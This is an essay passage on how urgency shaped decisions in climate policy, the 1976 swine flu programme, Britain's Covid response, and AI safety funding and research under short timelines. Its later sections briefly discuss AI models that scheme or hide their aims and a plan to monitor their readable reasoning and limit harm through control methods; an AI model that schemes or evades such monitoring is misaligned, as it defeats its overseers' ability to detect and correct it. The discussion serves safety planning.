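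In Britain, many climate emergency declarations were backed by little action. For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) interviewed people involved in London's declarations, and they describe a gap between rhetoric and action. Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports on an environmental law charity's later review of British councils' climate work. The charity found many good projects, but many councils had no clear milestones for cutting emissions and no system for monitoring them.

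Binding duties seem to do more than emergency declarations. LSE's *Climate Change Laws of the World* cites a 2024 study of Ireland, where the law requires public bodies to make decisions "consistent with" the national climate plan. The study linked this wording to greater accountability. An official who approves a new road has to show that it fits the plan, but may never have to consider a declaration.

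### Urgency and risky remedies

Asayama and colleagues fear that people who are short of time will accept dangerous shortcuts, and their main example is solar geoengineering. It could stop warming quickly, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air. In *Engineering climate debt*, Asayama and Hulme (2019) compare it to subprime mortgage lending, because a government that uses it to hide warming while delaying emissions cuts builds up debts it may be unable to repay.

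The debt would grow quickly. If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes a year for ten years and used geoengineering to hide the effect, it would later have to remove 400 billion tonnes. At the £200 a tonne in Allen's example, that would cost £80 trillion, roughly ten times what the world spends on energy in a year. People would have to keep reflecting sunlight until someone removed the carbon.

It is unclear whether a deadline makes people more willing to take this risk. Asayama and colleagues rely on research into scarcity and overborrowing, which has had mixed results in replication. The 63-country experiment doesn't help answer the question, because none of its nine policies, which included carbon taxes, better public transport and forest protection, was a gamble of this sort.

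Some extra willingness to use geoengineering would be reasonable if time really were short. Suppose geoengineering would do 10 units of harm through side effects but prevent 40 units of harm if severe warming struck before emissions fell. It would be worth using if the chance of such warming were above 25 per cent. A minister whose estimate of that chance rises from 10 to 50 per cent because of new measurements should come to support it. If her estimate rises because she mistook the earliest date in a forecast for the expected one, she will accept the side effects for no good reason. An experiment could test for this mistake by telling some officials "12 years" and others "12 to 34 years, most likely about 22", then asking both groups how willing they are to use geoengineering.

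The University of Sheffield's *Climate emergencies* summarises a review of research on emergency declarations. Despite fears of authoritarian government, the review found no sign so far that governments had used the declarations to restrict people's freedoms.

### When the date passes

In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Three years later, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that the deadline had passed and asked what people were supposed to do next.

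In data collected in 2022 and 2023, Vlasceanu and colleagues still found high belief in climate change and majority support for climate policies in every country they surveyed. But few of their participants can have heard of the *Nature* essay, so the results are weak evidence of what will happen if millions of people remember being told that they had until 2030.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the trust a forecaster loses could depend heavily on how certain listeners thought she was. Suppose a listener considers a forecaster equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist, and thinks that a disaster predicted by an alarmist has only a 2 per cent chance of happening by the date she names. If she gives a 20 per cent chance and nothing happens, his confidence that she is well informed should fall only from 50 to 45 per cent, because a well-informed forecaster would also have expected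 nothing to happen. If he heard her as 95 per cent sure, it should fall to about 5 per cent. This supports Ord's warning about naming years in public, since most of the lost trust comes from the certainty that listeners add.

People who believed the deadline may instead decide, after it passes, that they have lost. For climate change they would be wrong. Allen points out that each year of emissions, in 2031 as in 2029, adds another 40 billion tonnes for today's teenagers to clean up.

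### Where the comparison with AI fails

That answer to fatalism depends on the harm being gradual. At Allen's rate of just over 0.2°C a decade, a climate law that takes effect two years late allows about 0.04°C of extra warming, so it keeps most of its benefit. But an AI inspection treaty that takes effect two years after an AI takeover may achieve nothing. It could really be "too late" to prevent that kind of harm, and a campaigner who says so isn't necessarily inventing a threshold. Climate is a better guide to AI harms that would build up over time, such as unemployment.

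The date is also much harder to estimate for AI. The IPCC had more than a century of warming data and a well-measured relationship between emissions and temperature, and still gave a range of 22 years. Kokotajlo and Erdil have the same public evidence about AI but disagree widely about when it will surpass human experts. A climate countdown clock can divide the remaining carbon budget by yearly emissions, but nobody knows how much AI research remains before that point, so a clock for AI would have to rely on its maker's opinion.

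The experiments on alarm may apply better to AI, because they concern how people react to a warning rather than how the danger works. But most participants in the 63-country experiment already believed in climate change, while most Swedes in the 2024 survey did not expect AI ever to match humans at every job. If doubters respond to AI warnings as they did to climate warnings, alarming messages could reduce support among a much larger share of the public.

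## Did urgency help or harm decisions in pandemics?

Infections can multiply several times in a fortnight, so a delay that would barely matter when passing a climate law can cause thousands of deaths in a pandemic. Health officials often have to act before they know how bad an outbreak will be. In 1976 the American government rushed to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came, and in early 2020 the British government was slow to respond to Covid-19.

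### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a new flu virus broke out at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey. Investigators found one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 recruits who had apparently caught the virus and resisted it. The virus was related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 450,000 Americans. By March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

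Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next from official files and interviews. On 10 March an expert committee met under David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of those present put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they kept these figures to themselves because they regarded them as personal judgements rather than science. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

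One committee member, Russell Alexander, wanted to know what evidence would make the committee switch from preparing to vaccinate everybody to storing the vaccine. The committee never answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storing it, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

Sencer then wrote a memo that treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, which he described as "go or no go". Only the decision to make it was urgent, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order them within about two weeks. Officials had months to decide whether to vaccinate people. But when the plan reached the White House, the deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to make President Gerald Ford decide twice. Another participant called the memo "a gun to our head", because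 it would leak if Ford turned it down.

Officials also described the danger in stronger terms as the message passed upwards. Experts had thought the odds were between 2 and 20 per cent, which Sencer's memo turned into "a strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that there would be a major epidemic in the autumn, and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

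Ford announced the programme in March. In July he asked whether anything had changed, and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, since nobody had found new cases. Cooper's answer couldn't reflect that change because, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, a probability described as "unknown" can't drop.

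A numerical estimate of the risk could have changed with the evidence. Suppose Ford had put the chance of a pandemic at 10 per cent in March, and that a virus capable of causing one had a 90 per cent chance of being detected somewhere by July. After four months without a case, he should have lowered his estimate to about 1 per cent.

The programme nearly collapsed that summer, when insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. Then an unexplained disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu was a suspected cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out, but by then a bill to rescue the programme had enough support that Congress passed it a few days later, in August.

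Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season, and doctors had found only one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. They had also begun to see cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Vaccination seemed to make the syndrome 11 times as likely, but the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

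### Whether the bet was a bad one

Vaccinating early could have been a reasonable bet because the risk from the vaccine was small, though people in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco. The alternative was to make the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak before using it. Waiting would have avoided the 20 deaths if no pandemic came, but more people would have died if one did, because they would have been vaccinated later. If *p* is the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating early saves more lives on average when waiting would lead to more than 20(1 − *p*)/*p* additional deaths in a pandemic.

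| Chance of the pandemic | Lives that waiting must cost before vaccinating early is better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80 |
| 2% | 980 |
| 0.04% | about 50,000 |

The bottom row is for someone who gives the virus a 2 per cent chance of spreading and a separate 2 per cent chance of being as deadly as it was in 1918. Even she could defend vaccinating early if she expected such a pandemic to kill a million people and thought that waiting would cause more than one in 20 of those deaths.

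This calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the people who survived paralysis, the $135 million that Congress provided, and the damage to the CDC's reputation, which could make people ignore a correct warning later. Officials couldn't have done it in March, because nobody knew the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome then. They could still have compared the two plans, but Sencer's memo gave them little chance to.

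In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that all-out action was a mistake because the danger was not clear enough. They would have started producing vaccine at once but begun mass vaccination only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The main dispute is whether that would have been fast enough. Leading sceptics claimed afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, while Sencer's staff thought that even a short lag might be too long.

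The officials reviewed the programme in June, July and December, but nobody had written down in March what the plan assumed, which included one dose per person, willing insurers and good publicity. Without such a list, or an answer to Alexander's question, Ford could check in July only whether a pandemic was still possible, which it always would be.

### Britain in early 2020

Waiting for a second outbreak was a serious option in 1976 because the virus seemed to have disappeared. British ministers in early 2020 faced a virus that was already spreading. If infections double every five days, 1,000 infections become about 2,600 in a week and 48,500 in four weeks.

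The public inquiry into Britain's Covid-19 response, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 per cent of the population. It had also become clear that the system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate, but the governments didn't speed up their response.

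Ministers had been told about the danger but didn't act as though it was close. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* gives some reasons. Britain was testing too few people to see how far the virus had spread, the health department gave misleading assurances, and many officials believed the country was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if ill, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

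The government felt too little urgency in February, which put it under severe time pressure in March. Hallett thinks that if it had introduced the measures of 16 March sooner, it would at least have had time to see whether they were working. The lockdown might then have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. Instead, ministers had a week, and they had made no plans for imposing or lifting a lockdown and hadn't looked hard enough at how closing schools would affect children. Given the advice they had by then, Hallett still rejects the criticism that they were wrong to order the lockdown.

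The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's best-known figure is a 2021 modelling estimate that starting the lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48 per cent (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

The figure doesn't quite measure what the inquiry said it did. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), written for Britain's statistics regulator, explains that the model moved both the lockdown and the earlier voluntary measures forward by a week. A lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures would probably have saved fewer lives. Humpherson also objected that the inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" the figure. The inquiry's secretary accepted that this was too definite but stood by the conclusion that the lockdown should have come a week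 earlier, which also rested on other evidence (Connah, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

The correction barely weakens the case for urgency, because in the model the government does everything a week sooner. But it does show how easily writers drop the uncertainty from an expert's estimate when they summarize it for busy readers, even when they have years rather than days to write.

### Four governments in the same autumn

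A second wave came in the autumn of 2020, when ministers had better data and ample warning. The UK's four governments responded at different speeds, which allows a rough comparison. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but didn't begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. In England, ministers decided against a short lockdown in late September or early October, then imposed a longer one on 5 November.

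This fits the view that acting early allows a government to do less. It fits less well with the threat-rigidity claim that central control goes with familiar responses. A small group of ministers made Scotland's decisions, while the whole Cabinet took part in Wales's, yet Scotland moved faster. Northern Ireland's power-sharing ministers quarrelled and let restrictions lapse for a week before bringing them back. This is only a reason to doubt a simple rule about central control, because there were just four governments, and they also differed in geography and in how much virus they started with.

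A good outcome could also hide a poor decision. Advisers repeatedly named a variant that could escape the vaccines as the biggest strategic risk, but none of the governments had a detailed plan for one when Omicron arrived in late 2021. More than 30,000 people in the UK died with Covid between November 2021 and June 2022. The governments were lucky that Omicron was less severe than earlier variants, and Hallett concludes that the result would otherwise have been disastrous.

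### Fast trials and a fast authorisation

Researchers under the same pressure in the same months produced some of the best and some of the worst research of the pandemic. The RECOVERY trial, run from Oxford, took nine days to set up once officials had classed it as urgent, and recruited 10,000 hospital patients in two months. The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care or one of several existing drugs. Within 100 days they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, improved survival and that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir-ritonavir did not.

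*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that among patients on ventilators, 29.3 per cent of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4 per cent of the others. That is about one life saved for every eight patients treated. Patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator also benefited, though less. Among patients who needed neither, slightly more died with the drug (17.8 per cent) than without it (14 per cent). A doctor who had noticed only that dexamethasone seemed to help the sickest patients might have given it to everyone.

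*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out two weaknesses in the trial. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and the researchers grouped together people on very different amounts of oxygen. The first matters less when the outcome is death than when it is how well a patient feels. Hallett's inquiry estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021, although such estimates depend on assumptions about how many patients received the drug and how many of them would otherwise have died.

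On 28 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an emergency authorisation for doctors to use donated stocks of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine in hospital patients. The FDA revoked it 79 days later, on 15 June, because new information, including trial results, indicated that hydroxychloroquine might not work and that its possible benefits did not outweigh its risks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*).

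The FDA's decision was easy to reverse, and the agency did so quickly. The authorisation was also narrow. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020) explains that it covered patients only when a trial was unavailable or they couldn't feasibly take part. Such patients arguably had little to lose.

But doctors learn very little from treating people this way. Suppose they give a drug to 1,000 patients and 250 die. Without similar patients who didn't get it, they can't tell whether the drug saved 50 people or killed 50. If they instead give it to 500 patients chosen at random, and 125 die compared with 160 of the other 500, they have fairly good evidence that it works. While nobody knows whether a drug helps or harms, the patients who go without it aren't obviously worse off. The delay is also small, since RECOVERY took only nine days to start.

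RECOVERY was unusual, since thousands of trials had produced few effective treatments for hospital patients, according to a study of dexamethasone in a national cohort. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), Jung, Di Santo and colleagues compared 686 early Covid articles with older articles from the same journals. The journals had accepted the Covid articles after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the older ones, and the Covid articles scored lower on methodological quality for every type of study. Haste is the obvious explanation, though journals may also have accepted weaker work on Covid because readers were eager for any findings.

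Covid-19 vaccine development is a closer comparison with 1976. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* credits part of Britain's success to the government's willingness to fund vaccines "at risk", before anyone knew whether they would work. Ministers risked money to save time, while regulators still decided whether the vaccines were fit for use. Sencer could have done much the same by paying for the eggs needed to make the vaccine before deciding whether to inject people.

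### Panic and neglect

Governments often spend heavily on preparedness during an outbreak and then lose interest, which public health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect. With swine flu, the cycle took about a year. Congress provided $135 million for the swine flu programme in 1976. In March 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, returned to the 1975 policy, under which companies made vaccine for people at high risk and the federal government ran no programme. Late that year a new strain, Russian flu, appeared, and officials soon proposed a federal programme again.

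A decade without a severe pandemic is very weak evidence that the risk has gone down. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year, there is an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. But a quiet period can make neglect feel justified. A false alarm has a similar effect, because people who feel that officials misled them are less willing to pay for a response to the next warning.

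Work prompted by the 2009 swine flu pandemic remained useful after the alarm had passed. The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and Inside Story, an Australian magazine, reports that two Canadian doctors blamed the "ballyhoo" on the World Health Organization's rigid attachment to its existing plans. But a British review of the outbreak led to eight "hibernated" studies, which researchers designed in advance and kept ready to start. One of them informed RECOVERY, the COVID-19 treatment trial. This approach cost far less than keeping a mass vaccination programme going, and it didn't depend on people staying alarmed for 11 years.

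Support has become less certain again since Covid. In August 2025 the US health department said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although two of the main Covid vaccines were of this type. It argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well enough against respiratory infections, so the decision reflected a dispute about the technology as well as fading interest. In Britain, RECOVERY now tests treatments for flu and pneumonia with money from Flu Lab, a private organisation, and has recruited more than 3,500 patients for this work. In her 2026 report on vaccines and treatments, Hallett calls for continued investment in research.

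AI safety budgets could go through the same cycle much faster. A funder who reacted to every change in AI timeline forecasts might dismiss a team one year and try to hire it back the next.

### What separated good haste from bad

Speed alone doesn't explain which decisions went well. Sencer finished his memo three days after the committee met, and RECOVERY's researchers took only nine days to set up a trial that saved many lives.

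Preparation helped RECOVERY, and the lack of it hurt British ministers in March 2020. But those ministers were slow to worry partly because they were confident in existing plans. A hibernated trial is a safer kind of plan because researchers can use the same design whether or not the drug works, whereas a plan for one kind of outbreak may be useless or harmful in another.

Reversible steps limited the damage from mistakes. Storing a vaccine, unlike injecting it, leaves officials free to decide against using it. Some decisions are only partly reversible, and the irreversible part is easy to overlook. The FDA could withdraw its authorisation but couldn't undo the treatment of patients who had already taken the drug, and lifting a lockdown didn't give children back the months of school they had missed.

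The 1976 programme's surveillance system was better than any before it, and within about eleven weeks it helped officials identify a side effect that struck one person in 105,000. But officials had not tied the decision to continue to evidence on whether the virus was spreading. In the RECOVERY trial, the evidence bore directly on the decision because the trial existed to compare deaths, and hospitals began giving dexamethasone within hours of the result. A review date alone would not have been enough for Ford, who held a review in July but also needed to know beforehand what finding would change his mind.

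These are only a few cases, and they are famous largely because of how they ended. If swine flu had returned in the autumn of 1976, people might now admire Sencer's memo for its boldness, although it would have had the same faults. Other trials may have started as quickly as RECOVERY, with equally good plans, but received little attention because they found nothing. Preparation, reversibility and good evidence also tend to occur together in well-run organisations, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Neustadt and Fineberg relied partly on interviews with people who were still upset a year later, and Hallett judged ministers after the death toll was known.

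The comparison between RECOVERY and the FDA's authorisation is the strongest, because it involves the same drug in the same months. But the two countries had very different health systems and were making different kinds of decision. The comparison supports the narrow claim that people who feel an emergency is urgent can still collect good evidence without losing much time.

Waiting for a trigger is harder with AI. A dangerous flu would probably kill some people somewhere before it reached everyone, so officials could have watched for a second outbreak. An AI system that hides its aims might do serious harm without a comparable warning. A government would have to choose an earlier trigger, such as a worrying result in a safety test, and accept some false alarms.

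## How have short timelines changed the choices of safety researchers and funders?

The easiest change to measure is in how fast funders give money away. Coefficient Giving, which used to be called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the two programmes gives their recent totals:

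| Year | Technical AI safety, security and training people for the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion (expected for the whole year) | More than $150 million (so far) |

The writer's first reason for the AI figures is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Their timelines had shortened because of coding agents, AI companies' revenues and daily use of the models.

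Grantmakers also decide faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. By comparison, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs small early projects, had given away just under $35 million in total since 2017.

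In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker writes that as their team's timelines shortened, it spent more of its effort on creating new organisations by finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project start quickly.

### How much of the spending is due to timelines

Short timelines can't explain all of this growth. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending grew slightly faster than its AI safety spending. Short timelines could also have driven some of the biosecurity spending, because AI may help people make biological weapons. But the funder is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare, where the date of transformative AI matters much less. When discussing its work on lead poisoning, co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the funder's staff try to "move faster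 to spend down our resources".

Coefficient Giving's second reason for moving quickly is that it expects many new donors. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so a funder who expected that money would want to build them now even if she thought transformative AI was 20 years away.

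In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they would close it and spend what was left. According to *Closing the LTFF*, they did this mostly because they had other work they thought more valuable, and because many of their favourite grants were legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund. Fast spending like this is easy to misread as a sign that funders think time is short.

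Coefficient Giving also hasn't committed entirely to short timelines. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI for three years, which suggests it isn't certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2027.

It is harder to tell whether the faster decisions are good ones. The totals measure effort, and Coefficient Giving treats them only as a proxy for finding good opportunities. A shorter review makes sense if staff time is the main limit, as the funder says it is. But a very large grant to a badly chosen organisation wastes money and, if skilled people are scarcer than funding, may also keep researchers there for years when they would have done better work elsewhere.

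### Forecasts and priorities

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* comes closer than a funder's totals to showing how individual people's forecasts affect their choices. In February 2026 it asked people attending a summit on existential risk for their forecasts and priorities, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2033.

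Respondents who named 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who named a later year leaned substantially towards spending less. We would expect this if they accepted Greenblatt's argument that early arrival is riskier. Respondents with shorter timelines tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

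These are also opinions about what other people should fund. A respondent could call for more work on misaligned AI while working on something else herself. The question was ambiguous too. One reader of the results guessed that some respondents had imagined dividing a fixed budget and others every budget growing.

The respondents mostly wanted more work on institutions. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top and technical safety research ranked tenth of 14. A year earlier, a widely discussed plan for short timelines had been almost entirely technical.

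### A minimum plan for 2027

That plan came from Marius Hobbhahn's *What’s the short timeline plan?* (2025). Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company that shared this forecast and offered to follow his plan if it caused no more than three months' delay. He assumed there would be no scientific breakthroughs and no major new laws or treaties in the time left.

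He settled on two minimum goals. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, companies must be able to stop anyone from stealing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not get away with scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share.

His priorities followed from these goals. Since models then did much of their reasoning in words that people could read, he wanted companies to keep it that way, even if it doubled the cost of ordinary uses. He also wanted them to monitor that reasoning for signs of scheming. If it became unreadable, he thought they should assume the model was hostile and rely on methods that limit the harm it could do. He gave lower priority to fundamental research, including work on understanding what happens inside a model, because he thought it too risky to count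 on solving the fundamentals first.

This is a good example of a belief in short timelines sharpening someone's thinking. A person with 20 years can support all of these projects, but Hobbhahn had to say which he would give up. He also looked beyond the quickest options, noting that some security measures take years to build, so a company would have them in time only if it started before it seemed to need them.

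One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumed governments wouldn't act, and so left out work that might make them act, such as briefing senior officials and preparing emergency plans. Another thought he had said too little about alignment itself, because catching a model scheming helps only if the company then stops using it. A third objected to his claim that a plan without all of his top priorities would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn agreed that this was too strong and said he meant that leaving one out would create more risk than humanity should accept, which could be true even if catastrophe remained unlikely. Officials made a similar mistake in 1976, when they turned a small chance of a pandemic into a prediction of one.

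Hobbhahn had also suggested a prize for a better plan, and in July 2025 the announcement of a Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans linked to his post. So the post led to criticism and probably to more plans, but links between posts can't show whether any company changed its priorities because of it.

Early in 2025, some people in AI governance argued that recent events had made many existing strategies obsolete. Timelines had shortened, Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly caught up with American models while using much less computing power. They argued that people should give much less weight to plans that needed several years, expect less from European regulation, and learn to work with the new administration. They also favoured taking jobs at the leading AI companies, since outsiders might soon be unable to observe the most capable systems.

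Only part of this advice depends on timelines. A proposal written for a Democratic administration needed rewriting in January 2025 even if AI was 30 years away. One reader disputed the career advice, replying that researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. By 2026 Coefficient Giving thought that many people at those companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it launched a programme to find and fund founders. Both recommendations cited short timelines but differed over where a safety researcher can get the most done, which a timeline forecast cannot settle.

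### Borrowing from the future

Some people have changed their private lives as well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told *The Atlantic* that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Futurism's *AI Death Cult* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The Atlantic* that he expected humanity to be gone by the time he would retire. His statement describes a belief and doesn't show that he changed his own retirement plans.

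Even a very gloomy forecast is usually a reason to save less rather than nothing. Someone who sees a 70 per cent chance of dying before retirement still sees a 30 per cent chance of needing the money. Savings can also affect safety decisions long before retirement, because a researcher with a year's expenses in the bank can afford to resign from a company she no longer trusts.

Anna Salamon (2022) offered a way to judge such sacrifices in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* Salamon, who had worked on AI risk since at least 2008, kept meeting people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. She proposed two principles:

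- **It matters how long the emergency will last.** Someone with five hours to finish a task may do well to skip sleep. Someone with a year will get more done if she sleeps.
- **It matters how well people know what to do about it.** A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what extra money will buy, so it may be worth working long hours at a job that exhausts her. If she had no idea how to save the house, she would do better to keep her health, her friends and her ability to learn, since any of them might turn out to help.

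Salamon relied more on the second principle. She thought people's ideas about how to make AI safe were poor, and she wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or only after more than thirty. A shorter forecast alone would therefore not overturn her advice.

She also thought an emergency could be good for people. Some people who come close to death drop habits and obligations that never mattered to them, and AI risk might have the same effect. She judged whether the shock was useful by what happened to a person's long-term abilities. Someone it has helped will exercise, study and face up to awkward conversations, while someone who is sacrificing those abilities lives on stimulants and says there is no time to read a textbook.

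### Sixty hours a week

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disagreed with Salamon about burnout, although he said he was very unsure. He thought some people would be worth hiring if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. For such a person, trying the longer week might be the best choice even if they burned out and left the field, especially if many more people would be available to do the work later.

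Suppose a researcher can either work 60 hours a week for two years and then leave for good, or work 40 hours a week indefinitely. If each year's work is worth the same, the longer week gets more done only if AI arrives within three years. But her later work may be worth less, because AI may already have arrived or other people may have joined the field. If each year's work is worth a fixed percentage less than the previous year's, working the longer week produces more value when that percentage is above 42.

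A very steep decline in the value of safety work is less far-fetched now than it was in 2022. Someone whose forecast is in the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues gives a 50 per cent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 if nobody slows development. If she thinks her work will be useless once TED-AI arrives, its expected value falls by about half in just over a year.

But this calculation counts only hours. Salamon replied that she would agree with Shlegeris if safety depended on one known engineering project that would last a year or two. She thought the field instead needed people who could notice when a project no longer made sense, and she expected people working 35 hours a week to be better at this. She added that someone who just missed being hired by one organisation could still be useful elsewhere, so few people had to choose between working 60 hours and contributing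 nothing. Her reply assumed that superintelligence was more than two years away. Some forecasters now reject that assumption, but they could still accept her point that the field doesn't know what to do.

Rob Bensinger liked Salamon's essay but objected to treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate worlds, because a parent who saves for her child's education also has reason to care whether AI will kill the child first. He thought many people needed advice closer to the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves. Ben Pace doubted that free time does as much for people's abilities as Salamon suggested, since people spend much of it on things like watching YouTube.

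Salamon answered Bensinger partly from her own experience. Around 2016 she badly wanted a child but decided to wait, because she thought timelines were short and that she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings carefully and consulted people she trusted, who mostly thought the decision was sound. She later had what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", in which it was hard to care about anything and easier to go through the motions of trying. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view about having children.

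This is one person's account of her own mind, and she may be wrong about the cause. Her wider claims about burnout also rest on testimony. She writes that many people have told her they lost the ability to have serious hobbies after they became involved in AI safety or effective altruism. Pace thought the burnout he had seen came from bad working conditions, such as high expectations with little support, and from empty promises of community. Salamon replied that she had heard people use the AI emergency to justify not fixing bad working conditions. If so, a manager's short timelines could harm staff who don't share them.

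None of these accounts compares people with short timelines to similar people with long ones. They describe ways the belief could do harm, but they can't show how often it does, or whether the people who burned out would have lasted longer in another demanding job.

### Abandoned projects and hard problems

The leader of PauseAI US wrote in a forum post that people were dropping slow projects for faster and worse ones. This is also testimony, and the post gives no names or numbers. Some of those people may have been right to switch. But the lost time could add up, because forecasts moved markedly four times in 2025 and 2026. A researcher who spent three months looking for a better-timed project after each move would have lost one of those two years.

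One reader replied that people plan too much around a single median year, but that better forecasts help with this. Forecasting models sometimes give later dates than people hear from AI companies or at parties in San Francisco, so they can calm people as well as alarm them.

People in the field were describing a related habit as early as 2019. One said that "but timelines are short" had become a common reply to proposals for long-term work, sometimes from people who expected AI in as much as 25 years. According to this person, those people planned at most two years ahead instead of making 10-year plans, and never learned to plan further. The same person admitted sometimes using short timelines as an excuse to avoid hard problems. Another worried that desperate people were proposing long shots they didn't really expect to work, instead of first looking for any plan that could succeed and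 then trying to make it faster.

Emergencies can be attractive because they leave people with fewer choices. A reader who later reviewed Salamon's essay admitted being drawn to situations in which every move is forced, because they remove the uncertainty and some of the responsibility. A safety researcher who feels that way might welcome a short timeline if it spared her from choosing between two difficult research programmes.

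The 2019 discussion was about a harsher charge, that short timelines were partly a scam. The argument was that people who promise quick results attract more money. In 2009, for example, the founder of what became the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union backed the project on a huge scale, but the simulated brain never appeared. People asking for resources can also use the fear that a rival will build AI first. If people discuss the danger only in private, outsiders can't check whether it is real.

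Critics of this argument pointed out that incentives work in both directions, and that an equally persuasive essay could have explained why people exaggerate how far away AI is. AI researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had good reason to sound cautious, and many people with short timelines worked at nonprofits that had no product to sell. Someone else observed that nonprofits do sell advice, which becomes more valuable when a new technology is frightening.

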